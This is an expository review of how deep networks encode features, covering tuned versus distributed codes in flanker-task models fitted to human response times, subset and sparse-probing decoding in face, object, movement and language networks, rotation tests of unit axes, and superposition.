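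### Networks trained to give the correct answer

The fitted networks had to reproduce human behaviour as well as find the target. To separate the effects of these two demands, Jaffe and colleagues trained another 75 networks only to identify the target's true direction. These task-optimised networks had the same architecture, starting weights and training images, but output four probabilities instead of drift rates.

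They showed no congruency effect on accuracy, although they were on average more confident in their answers to congruent images. Their layers also differed from those of the fitted networks, mainly in Conv5 and Conv6:

| Measure in Conv5 and Conv6 | Fitted to people | Task-optimised |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding of target and flanker direction | high | similar |
| Information per unit about target and flanker direction | lower | substantially higher |
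| Share of selective (+) units | lower | higher |
| Share of complex units | higher | lower |
| Participation ratio | substantially higher | lower |
| Decoding of layout | higher | notably lower |

Jaffe and colleagues concluded that the task-optimised networks kept a simpler code, based mostly on separate groups of directionally tuned units. This comparison strengthens their case because both kinds of network share the same width, starting weights and images, so these can't explain the difference.

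Their explanation is that people's response times depend on where the flock is and how it is arranged, so a network that reproduces those times has to represent position and layout as well as the target. Layout significantly affected response times in 60 of the 75 people, and horizontal position did in 72. If the same units respond to both layout and direction, each will carry less information about direction alone. The results for layout fit this account, since units in the fitted networks carried more information about layout than those in the task-optimised networks. The results for position fit less well, since units in the task-optimised networks carried about as much information about position as those in the fitted networks, or slightly more.

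The two kinds of network also differ in how long they trained. Jaffe and colleagues analysed the fitted networks after 12,800 weight updates and the task-optimised networks after 1,600, because the task-optimised networks had converged much sooner. The extra training could account for part of the difference, but its effect is hard to predict, because longer training made the code less complex in the small digit-reading networks of Ehrlich and colleagues. Measuring both kinds of network at several points during training would separate the effect of the training goal from that of the number of updates.

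Jaffe and colleagues originally wrote that the fitted networks may learn "richer" representations. Two reviewers objected to the word. One pointed out that networks sometimes classify photographs by their backgrounds, and asked whether that would also count as having richer representations. The other, playing devil's advocate, suggested that the extra dimensions might be a side effect of performing the task less well. Jaffe and colleagues changed "richer" to "more complex", which is a fairer description but leaves open whether the added complexity helps the networks reproduce human behaviour.

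### Why some networks made more errors

Many psychologists attribute congruency effects to incomplete suppression of the flankers. On this view, networks that carry more information about the flankers should show larger effects. Jaffe and colleagues tested this across the 75 fitted networks using both flanker decoding and single-unit information about the flankers. Neither measure generally predicted the congruency effects on accuracy or response time. The only significant positive correlation was between flanker information and the accuracy effect in Conv3.

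They then looked at how the layer arranges its information about target and flankers. The target decoder's four decoding vectors span a subspace, the set of activation-space directions that can be made by combining them. The flanker decoder has its own subspace. Subspace alignment measures how much the two overlap:

1. Find four perpendicular axes of length 1 that span the target subspace, and another four that span the flanker subspace.
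2. Multiply the two sets of axes together, which gives a 4 × 4 matrix.
3. Calculate the matrix's four singular values. They are the cosines of the principal angles, which extend the angle between two lines to subspaces with more dimensions.
4. Average the four cosines.

The result is 1 if the subspaces coincide and 0 if they are orthogonal. For two lines, it is the cosine of the angle between them, such as 0.71 for 45 degrees.

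Alignment was high in Conv3, where decoders could read both target and flanker direction with over 90% accuracy. Jaffe and colleagues interpret this as a representation of direction that target and flankers share. Alignment fell in the later layers. From Conv4 onwards, networks with higher alignment had a larger congruency effect on accuracy. The task-optimised networks, which had no such effect, also had lower alignment from Conv3 onwards. Alignment did not predict the congruency effect on response time in any layer.

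Jaffe and colleagues propose that when the subspaces overlap, signals about the flankers leak into the part of the activity that later layers use to identify the target, which raises the drift rate for the wrong response. This would explain why the total amount of flanker information matters little. A network can carry a lot of it without harm if it lies along directions in activation space that don't affect the response.

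This account fits the correlations, but Jaffe and colleagues did not test whether changing the alignment in a network changes its errors. Flanker decoding was also at a disadvantage as a predictor because its accuracy remained relatively high in the later layers. If accuracy is close to its ceiling in most networks, it varies too little between them to predict much.

Random subspaces are less aligned in wider layers, so width may explain some of the difference in alignment between layers. Two random four-dimensional subspaces have an average alignment of about 0.15 in a layer of 128 units, 0.11 with 256 units and 0.05 with 1,024. But the largest fall in alignment came between Conv4 and Conv5, which have the same number of channels, so width is not the main reason for it.

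Low alignment is compatible with both tuned and distributed codes. Suppose a layer has one group of units that respond only to the target's direction and another that respond only to the flankers'. The target decoder can use the first group and the flanker decoder the second, so the alignment is 0, yet every unit has a simple label. If we rotated the layer, the information would spread over all the units, but the angles between the two subspaces would stay the same. The alignment results help explain the networks' errors, but they do not show which kind of code the later layers use.

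### Time and the decision model

A reviewer who specialises in decision models doubted that the orthogonal arrangement explains human errors at all. On incongruent trials, people made more errors when they responded quickly, while the fitted networks made more errors when they responded slowly. Many psychologists explain the human pattern by proposing that the flankers' influence starts strong and weakens during the trial. The fitted networks cannot reproduce this weakening because their drift rates stay constant within a trial.

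The reviewer suggested that the networks may have learned to separate target and flankers in their layers only because the decision model gave them no way to do so over time. In a model with changing drift rates, the visual layers might not need to separate them, and all of the conflict could arise when the decision stage reads out the layers' activity. *A Normative Theory of Decision Making from Multiple Stimuli* (2026) describes a model in which conflict arises in the decision process and the flankers affect the response only by changing the inferred probability of each target direction.

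Jaffe and colleagues replied that their result concerns differences in average accuracy between people, which can be studied without modelling changes within a trial. They added that the two kinds of mechanism could work together. The editors of *eLife*, which published the study, called the evidence solid in their assessment but noted "a gap between the model and the behavioral data".

This dispute matters more for the comparison with the task-optimised networks than for the dissociation itself, which is a measurement of the trained networks whether or not they resemble people. Because the accumulator's drift rates are constant, the image can influence a response only through the network's four outputs. A different decision model might produce some of the image's effect on responses itself, leaving Conv5 and Conv6 with a code closer to that of the task-optimised networks.

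### Whether the code became distributed

In the version first reviewed, Jaffe and colleagues wrote that the dissociation "implies" a transition to a distributed code. One reviewer asked why this was the only reasonable explanation and wrote that "many other explanations could be construed". Jaffe and colleagues changed "implies" to "suggests" in that passage, but the published paper still uses "implies" in the section on the task-optimised networks.

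Another reviewer found the interpretation of the rise and fall "somewhat of a stretch" and asked what a normalised score of 0.1 means. Jaffe and colleagues answered that the scale runs from 0 for complete independence to 1 for a perfect relationship. A unit active on 80% of left-pointing targets and 20% of the others scores about 0.11. But a layer also averages 0.1 if a quarter of its units are perfect detectors for one direction and the rest are unrelated to direction.

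The sorting of units is more direct evidence of a change in the code. The increase in complex units suggests that more units depend on the target's direction without clearly preferring one. If units unrelated to direction had only replaced many of the detectors in Conv5 and Conv6, the share of selective (+) units would have fallen without this increase. But direction may have only a tiny effect on a complex unit, and the selective (+) units that remain in Conv6 might still provide most of what the decoder needs.

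Complex units also differ from units with mixed selectivity. Jaffe and colleagues speculate that an increase in mixed selectivity partly explains the higher dimensionality, but they sort units only by target direction. A unit that responds to left-pointing targets in cross-shaped flocks can count as selective (+) even though it mixes direction with layout. Testing each unit for effects of direction, layout and their combination would measure mixing directly.

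The rise in selective (−) units is harder to interpret, because the target and flankers never point the same way in incongruent images. Suppose a unit responds only to left-pointing flankers. It is silent whenever the target points left but active on a third of the images with any other target direction, if all combinations are equally common. The sorting rule would label it selective (−) for left targets, and it would carry 0.12 bits about the target's direction, although it doesn't respond to the target at all.

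A purely tuned code could therefore produce several of the observed changes. Suppose many units in Conv4 respond to any bird pointing in their preferred direction, whether it is the target or a flanker. Each carries 0.31 bits about the target, as calculated earlier. Suppose also that in a later layer, some units respond only to the target and carry 0.81 bits each about it, while others respond only to the flankers and carry 0.12 bits each about the target. If fewer than about 27% of these later units respond to the target, the average information about it is lower than in Conv4. Selective (+) units also become rarer, selective (−) units become more common and alignment falls, even though every unit responds to a single feature.

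This can't be the whole explanation, because it would make the average information about flanker direction rise steeply, and in the fitted networks that average fell. The example also has no complex units. But it shows why the share of selective (−) units is weak evidence for a distributed code unless we know how the same units respond to the flankers.

Layer width can't explain the first part of the drop, from Conv4 to Conv5, because both layers have 128 channels. Conv6 has 256, so a similar number of useful units would make up a smaller share of the layer and lower the average. Jaffe and colleagues also excluded silent channels, and the share they excluded varied between layers, which could affect the average.

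The participation ratio adds only limited support. Jaffe and colleagues subtracted the average for each target direction, so the ratio measures how activity varies among images with the same target. Much of this variation comes from layout, position and flankers. A simple tuned code can produce a high or low ratio, depending on its noise. In a layer of 128 units, each tuned to one direction, the ratio would be 128, the highest possible value, if each unit had independent noise of equal size, but 1 if all the units shared a single source of noise.

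Rotating a layer's activations also leaves the eigenvalues unchanged, so a local code and the distributed code produced by rotating it have the same participation ratio. A few highly variable units can also dominate the ratio. If one of 128 independent units had a variance of 100 and the others each had a variance of 1, the ratio would be only about 5. Jaffe and colleagues mention rescaling the activations for the decoders but not for the participation ratio, so a change in the relative size of the units' responses could have contributed to the ratio's rise.

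An earlier version of the paper suggested another reason for the rise in dimensionality, which was that separating the target from the flankers might have removed correlations between units. Alignment fell most between Conv4 and Conv5, where the participation ratio also grew most. But alignment fell by a similar amount in the task-optimised networks, whose dimensionality grew much less. Jaffe and colleagues concluded that the difference between the two kinds of network may be due mainly to other factors, such as mixed selectivity.

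One reviewer asked what would happen if the decision model received the output of a network with only three or four convolutional layers, ending before the code appears to change. Jaffe and colleagues replied that networks with three to five layers had generally failed to reach human accuracy in preliminary tests. They had not examined the codes in these networks, and shallower networks also have a different number of weights, so the failure doesn't show that the task needs a distributed code.

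The results make it likely that fewer units in Conv5 and Conv6 are clearly tuned to the target's direction. They do not show whether the decoder, or the network itself, still relies on the remaining tuned units. Jaffe and colleagues do not report decoding from selected groups of units, rotating the activations or silencing units. Jaffe, Schafer and colleagues (2025) released the weights of all 150 networks in *Data and models for "An image-computable model of speeded decision-making"*, so anyone could now run these tests without training new networks.

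## How many units a decoder needs: face, object, movement and language networks

One way to find out whether a few units hold most of a layer's information about a feature is to let the decoder read only some of them. In the arrow networks, this would show whether the remaining tuned units in Conv5 and Conv6 are enough to identify the target's direction. The test has five steps:

1. Set some images aside for testing.
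2. Use the other images to rank the units by how well each one separates the values of the feature.
3. On those same images, train a decoder that reads the k best units, and more decoders that each read k random units.
4. Test all the decoders on the images set aside.
5. Repeat for k = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, up to the whole layer.

The result is two curves of accuracy against the number of units, one for the best units and one for random units.

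### The curves each code predicts

The table gives the expected accuracy for four invented layers of 256 units. The feature has two equally common values, left and right. In the second and third layers, the units vary independently. The fourth layer started with one perfect unit and 255 unrelated ones, and a Hadamard matrix then mixed them, as in the earlier example with four units.

| Layer | 4 random units | 16 random units | 64 random units | All 256 | Best 4 |
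|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 perfect detectors, 252 unrelated units | 53% | 61% | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| 256 good units (d′ = 1) | 84% | 98% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 84% |
| 256 weak units (d′ = 0.2) | 58% | 66% | 79% | 94.5% | 58% |
| 1 perfect unit, rotated over all 256 | 55% | 60% | 72% | 100% | 55% |

The random curve alone can mislead because it rises at a similar pace for the first layer, which has four perfect detectors, and the third, which has 256 weak units. In the first layer, it rises because a larger random set is more likely to include a detector. The best four units distinguish the two layers, scoring 100% in the first and 58% in the third. Scores also vary more among random sets in the first layer, where 77% of sets of 16 units contain no detector and score 50%, while the other 23% score 100%. In the third layer, all sets of 16 score about the same.

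If all the units were exact copies, including their noise, the curve would be flat, because one unit would decode as well as 256. But neither curve clearly distinguishes the weak units from the rotated ones, because the test measures how concentrated a code is, and both layers spread the information evenly.

### Choosing the best units

Testing on new images matters even more when we choose units by ranking them than it does for an ordinary decoder. Suppose that none of a layer's 1,024 units carries information about direction, and we rank them on 100 images. By chance, the best 16 would together separate left from right on those images with about 86% accuracy, but they would score 50% on new images. Splitting the 100 images into training and test sets after the ranking would not solve the problem, because we would have chosen the units partly for how well they fit the test images.

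*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) avoids this by repeating the selection each time it splits the training data, and by testing on separate examples. It decodes the topic or sentiment of texts from the features of sparse autoencoders, which re-express a layer's activity as a large set of rarely active features. It also reports the accuracy of decoding from randomly chosen features as a baseline.

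The number of units a decoder needs also depends on how the units are ranked. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) lists several ranking methods, including a unit's mutual information with the label and the difference between its class means. Both judge each unit alone, so they can miss units that are useful only in combination. In the noise-cancelling pair described earlier, the second unit carries no information by itself and would rank last, although the decoder needs it to reach 100%.

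Trying every combination would solve this, but there are about 175 million ways to choose four units out of 256. Gurnee and colleagues therefore used two methods that consider units together. One trains a decoder, keeps the units with the largest weights, and repeats with fewer units each time. The other finds the provably best set, but is feasible only for small k. Both first discard the units with the smallest differences between class means, so they could still miss the second unit of the pair.

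When the decoded variable has more than two values, the top units in a single ranking can also all detect the same value. For example, the four best units in an arrow network might all be "left" detectors. Ranking the units separately for each direction avoids this.

### Identity, gender and viewpoint in one face layer

Parde and colleagues ran the random-sampling part of this test on the face-recognition network mentioned earlier, which was trained on 5.7 million images of 58,020 people. They drew 50 random sets of top-layer units at each size from 512 down to two, halving the size each time, and tested them on the same 22,357 images of 3,531 people as before.

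For identity, they measured how similar the activations were between pairs of images instead of training a decoder. They compared each of 5,562 images with each of another 5,562, about 31 million pairs. They scored this by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random pair showing the same person is more similar than a random pair showing different people. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect measure gives 1.

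They trained linear decoders for gender and viewpoint (the angle by which the head turns away from the camera) on all images of 3,231 people and tested them on images of the other 300, rotating the groups until everyone had been in a test set.

| Feature | All 512 units | Random subsets | Average variance explained per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | AUC about 1.0 | 0.95 with 16 units, 0.80 with 4, 0.72 with 2 | 69.1% |
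| Gender | 91.1% correct | steady decline | 0.45% |
| Viewpoint | error of 7.35 degrees | at chance with 32 units | 0.20% |

A person's identity can be decoded from almost any small set of units, as in the layer of good units in the earlier table. Accuracy keeps rising as units are added, whereas it would stay flat if the units were copies of one another. The units' activations are also nearly uncorrelated, with 95% of the correlations between pairs below 0.17 in absolute value. Parde and colleagues concluded that different units carry different information about identity.

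Sixteen units are still far too few to identify a person. With an AUC of 0.95, about 5% of the time a photo of a person is more similar to a photo of someone else than to another photo of that person. In a collection with one photo of each of the 3,531 people, roughly 175 strangers would rank above the right person. The flat part of the curve, between 512 and 32 units, may also hide a considerable loss, because an AUC close to 1 has almost no room to rise.

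The effect sizes for the three features are not directly comparable, for two reasons. First, identity would explain about 16% of a unit's variance by chance alone, as calculated earlier, while gender, with only two groups, would explain less than 0.01%. Correcting for chance lowers the average for identity from 69% to about 63%. Second, identity must explain at least as much variance as gender, because each person in the data has a single gender label, so any difference between men and women is also a difference between people. But neither reason comes close to explaining the gap between 63% and 0.45%.

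The gender results are consistent with many units each carrying a little information that adds up. If gender explains 0.45% of a unit's variance, that unit's d′ is about 0.14. If 512 such units varied independently, the best weighted sum of their responses would classify gender correctly about 94% of the time, close to the 91.1% that Parde and colleagues measured. A few strong gender detectors can't account for this accuracy, because gender explains at most 4.1% of any unit's variance. Even a unit at that maximum would be right only about 58% of the time if men and women were equally common.

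Viewpoint takes the most units to decode. Parde and colleagues report that estimating it accurately required nearly half of the layer's units. Only 54.7% of the units differed significantly between viewpoints, compared with 71.5% for gender and 100% for identity.

In the published version of the study, *Closing the gap between single-unit and neural population codes*, Parde, Colón and colleagues (2021) repeated the analysis in a second face network with a different architecture and found the same pattern. They warn against comparing the three accuracies in absolute terms, since an AUC, a percentage and an error in degrees measure different things. The shapes of the curves are safer to compare, though they also depend on how hard each test is. They also argue that calling a layer "sparse" or "distributed" makes sense only for a specific feature, because the same 512 units hold all three codes.

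Whether the identity units are tuned is more debatable. In *Face identity coding in the deep neural network and primate brain*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2022) identified a subset of units in another face network that were selective for particular identities and could also tell new faces apart. Parde and colleagues would expect an experimenter to find such units in their network too. They call these "identity-separator units" because low and medium activations help to separate people, as high ones do. If a unit has a different activation level for each person, identity explains all of its variance even though the unit isn't a detector for any one person, much like the four-level arrow unit described earlier.

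### Object categories and edges in VGG-16

In VGG-16, single-unit information about the category of the pictured object rises together with decoding accuracy, so there is no gap between them. Muratore and colleagues trained linear decoders to sort photographs into ten categories, using 250 images per category for training and 50 for testing. They drew 200 random sets of 100 units from each layer, keeping the set size the same so that wider layers had no advantage.

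Tafazoli and colleagues had found the same relationship in rats. Across four visual areas, the median neuron's information about object identity rose along with the accuracy of decoders that read many neurons, so the rat visual cortex shows no gap between the two measures either.

Units in an untrained copy of VGG-16 showed no rise in category information, so the rise in the trained network comes from learning. But decoding from the untrained copy was above chance, and for the first half of the layers it was about as good as decoding from the trained network. In those layers, the decoder seems to use differences between the photographs that remain after any set of random filters. With only one subset size, we can't tell whether the later layers hold a few strong category units or many moderate ones.

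Single-unit information about edge orientation falls after the fifth convolutional layer. Without decoding from groups of units, it is unclear whether the network discards orientation or spreads it over more units. In the control described earlier for contrast, with random weights after the fifth layer, orientation information still dropped sharply but stayed higher than in the fully trained network. The architecture therefore causes part of the drop and training causes the rest. Muratore and colleagues suggest that the growing image patches may cause the architectural part. Information about corners, which they defined as pairs of edge orientations, also peaked in the fifth layer but fell more gradually.

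A subset curve could help settle the question, but it would need a different definition of the feature. Muratore and colleagues related each unit to the main edge in its own image patch, so the correct orientation usually differed between two units in a layer. To decode orientation from a population, we would have to choose one fixed region of the image and read all the units whose patches cover it. If later layers reached the same accuracy but needed more units, the information would have spread across more units. If accuracy fell even with every unit included, the network would have discarded the information or put it in a form that a linear decoder can't read.

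### Movement and letters in a simulated arm

Sandbrink, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023), in *Contrasting action and posture coding with hierarchical deep neural network models*, compared tuning and decoding in networks that model proprioception, the sense of where one's body is and how it moves. They simulated an arm with 25 muscles whose hand traces one of 20 letters at different places, sizes and speeds. The networks received the length and velocity of each muscle over 4.8 seconds. Some learned to name the letter, and others with the same architectures learned to report the hand's position at each moment.

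They tested whether each unit was tuned to the direction of the hand's movement by fitting the curve

activation = α cos(θ − θ₀) + β,

where θ is the current direction of movement and θ₀ is the direction the unit prefers. They counted a unit as tuned if the curve explained more than 20% of its variance on new movements. They tested position, speed and acceleration in similar ways. To measure what whole layers represent, they decoded the same quantities from all of a layer's units with linear regression.

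| Training task | Direction tuning | Position tuning | What whole layers represent better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the letter | strong, fading in the last layers | weak | direction and speed |
| Report the position | almost none | strong | position |

When the training task left fewer units tuned to a quantity, it also made that quantity harder to decode from the whole layer. So having fewer tuned units sometimes does reflect a loss of information, or at least of information a linear decoder can read.

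The table should be compared with results from untrained networks, which had about as much direction tuning as the networks that named letters. Direction was also about as easy to decode from them. The tuning comes from the input, since muscle velocities already depend strongly on the direction of movement. Learning to name letters preserved this tuning and spread the units' preferred directions more evenly, while learning to report positions removed most of the tuning. Even networks trained to report velocity as well as position lost their direction tuning.

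The 20% cutoff could hide a distributed code. Suppose 100 units prefer the same direction, each unit's tuning curve explains 10% of its variance, and their noise is independent. None would count as tuned, but a weighted sum of them could explain about 92% of the variance in movement along that direction. Counting tuned units is therefore a poor substitute for decoding from subsets of units.

Single units identify letters less well than the whole layer does. The best network with separate layers for space and time identified 98.9% of letters correctly. Sandbrink and colleagues trained a classifier on each unit in its final layer and scored it on the letter it detected best. On an AUC rescaled so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the median unit scored 0.21, and no unit in any of five trained copies exceeded 0.40 (raw AUCs of about 0.61 and 0.70). They concluded that the network has no letter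 detectors and represents letters in a distributed way.

This rules out a few perfect detectors, but many weak units that each prefer a letter could produce the same scores. It is also compatible with the strong identity units in the face network, because the two studies used different measures. Sandbrink and colleagues measured how well a unit distinguishes one letter from the rest, while Parde and colleagues measured how much a unit's activation differs across all 3,531 people. A unit with a different medium activation for each letter could score well on Parde and colleagues' measure but poorly on Sandbrink and colleagues'.

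### Sparse probing in language models

In language models, testing how well a feature can be decoded from the best k units is called sparse probing. Gurnee and colleagues used it to look for more than 100 features in seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, reducing k from 256 to 1. They studied units in the layers that process each word or word fragment separately. Interpretability researchers usually call these units neurons.

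The language networks used different codes at different depths. In early layers, combinations of units represented phrases such as "social security". Three units in one layer were active for this phrase, but each was also active for many unrelated ones. The sum of their activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else. In the middle layers, some single units seemed to represent a broad context, such as French text or code in the programming language Go.

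Decoders needed fewer units on average in larger models, especially for programming languages and facts about people. The number changed little for parts of speech and compound words. Some features might need more units in a larger model, since it could replace one unit for text in capitals with separate units for abbreviations, shouting and constants in code.

If a decoder does poorly with one unit and well with several, the code may be distributed, or, as Gurnee and colleagues point out, the analyst's feature may be too broad. For example, a model could have one unit for each sport and none for athletes in general. A decoder would then need several units to recognise athletes, even though each unit has a clear label. Checking which units are active together can reveal this, because each athlete would activate only one of them. The check does not work for a feature such as "living female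 soccer player", because a model could represent it with one unit for each of the three properties, and all three would be active together.

The opposite mistake is also possible, as newer results show. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, ran sparse probing on 113 yes-or-no tasks, covering topics such as sentiment, facts and programming code. They treated each unit's positive and negative activations as two separate units. These are the average AUCs for three of the models:

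| Model | Best unit | Best 4 | Best 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 0.837 | 0.866 | 0.886 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.877 | 0.899 | 0.919 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.883 | 0.908 | 0.925 |

In Llama 3.1 8B, a decoder using only the best unit achieves about 90% of the improvement over chance that a decoder using 16 units achieves, so many of the features look local. The scores are somewhat too high, though, because Shabalin and Piotrowski report the layer that did best on the test data for each task.

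Shabalin and Piotrowski also checked whether the chosen units respond to the feature. They used 1,500 common word pairs, such as "public health", and tested whether a decoder could tell text containing each pair from text containing only one of its words. In each of the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B, the best unit had an average AUC of 0.85 to 0.89, and the best eight reached 0.98 to 0.99. But the text that activated each chosen unit most strongly contained the right word pair in almost none of the 1,500 cases. For transcoders, which are sparse networks trained to imitate a layer, it contained the right pair in 75.6% of cases.

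This check is strict, since a unit could respond to "public health" and respond even more strongly to something else, but the units for "social security" do behave this way. A high score for one unit shows that it separates the examples in the dataset, not that an observer who sees it become active in ordinary text could name the feature.

### When a few units are enough but not special

A small set of units can also predict a feature well even when many other sets would too. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) looked for units that distinguish AI-written from human text in BERT, an older language model. For each of six AI text generators, the selection method repeatedly chose the same 45 to 62 units out of 9,216. A decoder using only these units was right 86.5% to 97.2% of the time, compared with 90.5% to 98.8% for a decoder using all the units.

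Comparing the selected units with random sets of the same size shows how informative they are. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *H-Neurons* for hallucinations, which are plausible but false answers. In six language models, they selected fewer than one unit in a thousand by training a decoder that sets most of its weights to zero. On trivia questions, decoders that read the selected units were right 70% to 84% of the time, compared with 56% to 68% for decoders that read the same number of random units.

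The selected units clearly have an advantage. But the training data contained equal numbers of true and false answers, so the random sets' scores suggest that many other units also carry some information. In one test, on questions about things that do not exist, the selected units in Llama 3.1 8B scored lower than the random ones (43.1% versus 50.6%).

In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated the selection in Gemma 3 4B, which has 348,160 such units, on three sets of questions. Decoders using four to ten units predicted hallucinations with AUCs from 0.63 to 0.97. But 19 of the 22 selected units had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one unit that the method had left out. When Cavus and colleagues resampled the training data and selected again, two selections shared on average only 45% to 69% of the units that appeared in either. A decoder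 limited to few units tends to use one from each group of correlated units, so small changes in the data can change which one it uses.

This weakens the claim that hallucinations depend on a particular few units, but it is not evidence for a distributed code. Redundant units with the same label still form a simple tuned code, and a sparse decoder could select a different few of them each time.

Removing units from the decoder's input helps to tell these cases apart. After finding the best k units, we can exclude them, train a new decoder on the rest and repeat. In the invented layer with four perfect detectors, accuracy drops from 100% to 50% without them. In the layer of 256 good units, removing four makes almost no difference. In Conv6 of the arrow networks, we could exclude all the selective (+) units. If a new decoder still identified the target's direction almost perfectly, the other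 units would carry enough information. If accuracy fell sharply, much of the information would be in the selective units, despite the low average.

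## Testing whether the units' own axes matter

Decoding from selected units shows how concentrated a feature is among the units, but it doesn't test whether the units' own axes matter. We could describe the same activations with different axes, each a weighted combination of units. If the native axes (those of the network's own units) are special for a feature, single units should carry a different amount of information about it than arbitrary combinations do. The rotation test checks this by replacing every unit with such a combination and measuring how much information each combination carries on its own.

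### What a rotation changes

Let x be the list of a layer's activations for one image. An orthogonal matrix Q, whose rows have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, turns x into a new list Qx. Each entry of Qx is a weighted sum of the original activations and acts as a new unit. The Hadamard mixing described earlier is one example. Three properties follow from QᵀQ = I:

1. The distance between any two images stays the same, since |Qx − Qy|² = (x − y)ᵀQᵀQ(x − y) = |x − y|².
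2. Every linear decoder has an exact equivalent. If a decoder scores the original activations with w · x + b, the weights Qw give the rotated activations the same score, because (Qw) · (Qx) = w · x.
3. The equivalent decoder's weights are just as large overall, since |Qw|² = |w|². A decoder that penalises the sum of squared weights, such as a standard support vector machine, therefore makes the same predictions before and after the rotation.

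A penalty on the weights' absolute values, which favours decoders that read few units, lacks the third property. Rescaling each unit after the rotation also breaks the equivalence. Suppose two uncorrelated units have standard deviations of 10 and 1, and the second carries the signal. Rescaling the native units gives both a standard deviation of 1. But if we first rotate them by 45 degrees, both new units have a standard deviation of about 7.1, and rescaling them leaves the signal small. A decoder then needs weights about seven times as large to read it, which the penalty discourages. To avoid this, we should rescale the native units before rotating them, and not again afterwards.

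Rescaling first also prevents a misleading result. Suppose one of 128 units has a variance of 10,000 for reasons unrelated to the arrow, and the others have a variance of 1. A random rotation spreads the first unit's noise across all the new units, adding an average of 78 to the variance of each. Most native units would then look better than the rotated ones, whatever feature we tested.

### Running the test on a layer with the dissociation

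For Conv5 of an arrow network, the test would go as follows:

1. Take the table of activations for the incongruent images and rescale each unit.
2. Draw a random orthogonal matrix and use it to rotate the activations.
3. Train the linear decoder on the rotated activations, to confirm that its accuracy is the same.
4. Calculate how much information each rotated unit carries about target direction.
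5. Repeat with, say, 100 random matrices and compare the native units' scores with the resulting range.

The native and rotated versions have the same number of units, the same images and the same decoding accuracy, so none of these can explain a difference in single-unit information. If the native scores fall within the range for random rotations, the test gives no evidence that the units' own axes matter for target direction.

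Rotation hardly changes the mean score, as the Hadamard example showed, so the best unit's score is more useful for this comparison. The table below gives the best unit's accuracy on a two-valued feature in invented layers of 256 units.

| Layer | Best native unit | Best unit after a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 perfect detectors, 252 unrelated units | 100% | about 65% |
| 256 good units (d′ = 1) | 69% | about 93% |
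| 256 weak units (d′ = 0.2) | 54% | about 62% |
| 1 perfect unit, already randomly rotated | about 58% | about 58% |

The units' own axes are arbitrary only in the last layer. In the first layer, rotation makes the best unit less informative, as we would expect for a local code. In the second and third layers, it makes the best unit more informative, because the native units are all equally informative and a random rotation makes some much better and others almost useless. A native maximum below the random range is therefore also evidence that the axes matter, since the units share the signal more evenly than they would by chance.

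Bins with equal numbers of images treat native and rotated units differently, because the ReLU may make a native unit exactly zero on many images, while a rotated unit almost never is. Repeating the test with variance explained, or with a classifier based on a single unit, would show whether the binning affects the result.

If Jaffe and colleagues' interpretation is right, the best native units should clearly outperform the rotated ones in Conv4 and lose much of that advantage in Conv5 and Conv6. The networks trained only to give the right answer should keep more of the advantage. If it stayed as large in Conv5 as in Conv4, the drop in average information would more likely come from fewer units being tuned to the target than from the code becoming distributed.

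### Why training can favour unit axes

In a network without nonlinearities, the units' axes are arbitrary. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) gives the example of a network with two layers of weights, W₁ and W₂, which computes W₂W₁x. If we rotate the first layer's output with a matrix O, replacing W₂ with W₂O⁻¹ undoes the rotation, and the network computes the same function. Nothing makes training favor one version over the other.

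A ReLU breaks this symmetry because it acts on each unit separately. Suppose two units have the values 1 and −1 before the ReLU. Applying the ReLU gives (1, 0), and rotating that by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71). If we rotate first, we get (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged. Rotating the units before the ReLU would therefore change what the network computes. A unit's threshold can also filter out weak evidence for a feature, but only if the feature lies roughly along that unit's axis.

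This explains how the units' axes can become privileged, meaning that they differ systematically from random axes, but it does not show that any given feature will line up with a unit. The next layer's weights can undo a rotation applied after the ReLU, so they can read a feature equally well from one unit or from a combination of units.

Researchers can also look for privileged axes without choosing a feature, by comparing the units of two networks. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, compared two hypotheses about networks trained from different starting weights. The "arbitrary basis" hypothesis is that the networks learn similar representations with randomly rotated axes, while the "convergent basis" hypothesis is that their individual units also end up with similar tuning. Units in deep layers of image networks matched across networks better than chance, even when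 the networks had different architectures or training images, and rotating the axes made the match worse.

The 75 arrow networks are less suitable for this comparison because any similarity between their units could be left over from their shared starting point.

### Superposition

Even when unit axes are privileged, a layer may have more features to represent than units. It can still store them all in superposition, using overlapping directions in activation space.

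For example, two units can store three features along the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. To read a feature, a later unit projects the activations onto the feature's direction and sets negative results to zero. If only feature 1 is active, the three projections are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which give the correct readouts of 1, 0 and 0. If features 2 and 3 are active together, they partly cancel, and their readouts are 0.5 instead of 1. Single units can be ambiguous even when only one feature is active, since features 2 and 3 both set the first unit to −0.5.

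Wide layers have room for far more features, because random directions in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. In a layer of 128 units, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.09. If five other features are active, they disturb the readout of a given feature by about 0.2, against a signal of 1, and a threshold halfway between on and off is wrong less than 1% of the time. If 50 others are active, the disturbance is about 0.6 and the error rate about 21%. Superposition therefore works best when each feature is rarely active.

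Superposition is one reason single units may carry little information about a feature that a decoder can read well. But a code can be distributed without superposition, as in the Hadamard example, where four units held only four signals, along perpendicular directions. The arrow networks may not need superposition for their labelled features either. There are 4 × 4 × 7 = 112 combinations of target direction, flanker direction and layout, so Conv5 has enough units for one per combination, with 16 left over. However, the networks also represent position, and probably other features that nobody has labelled.

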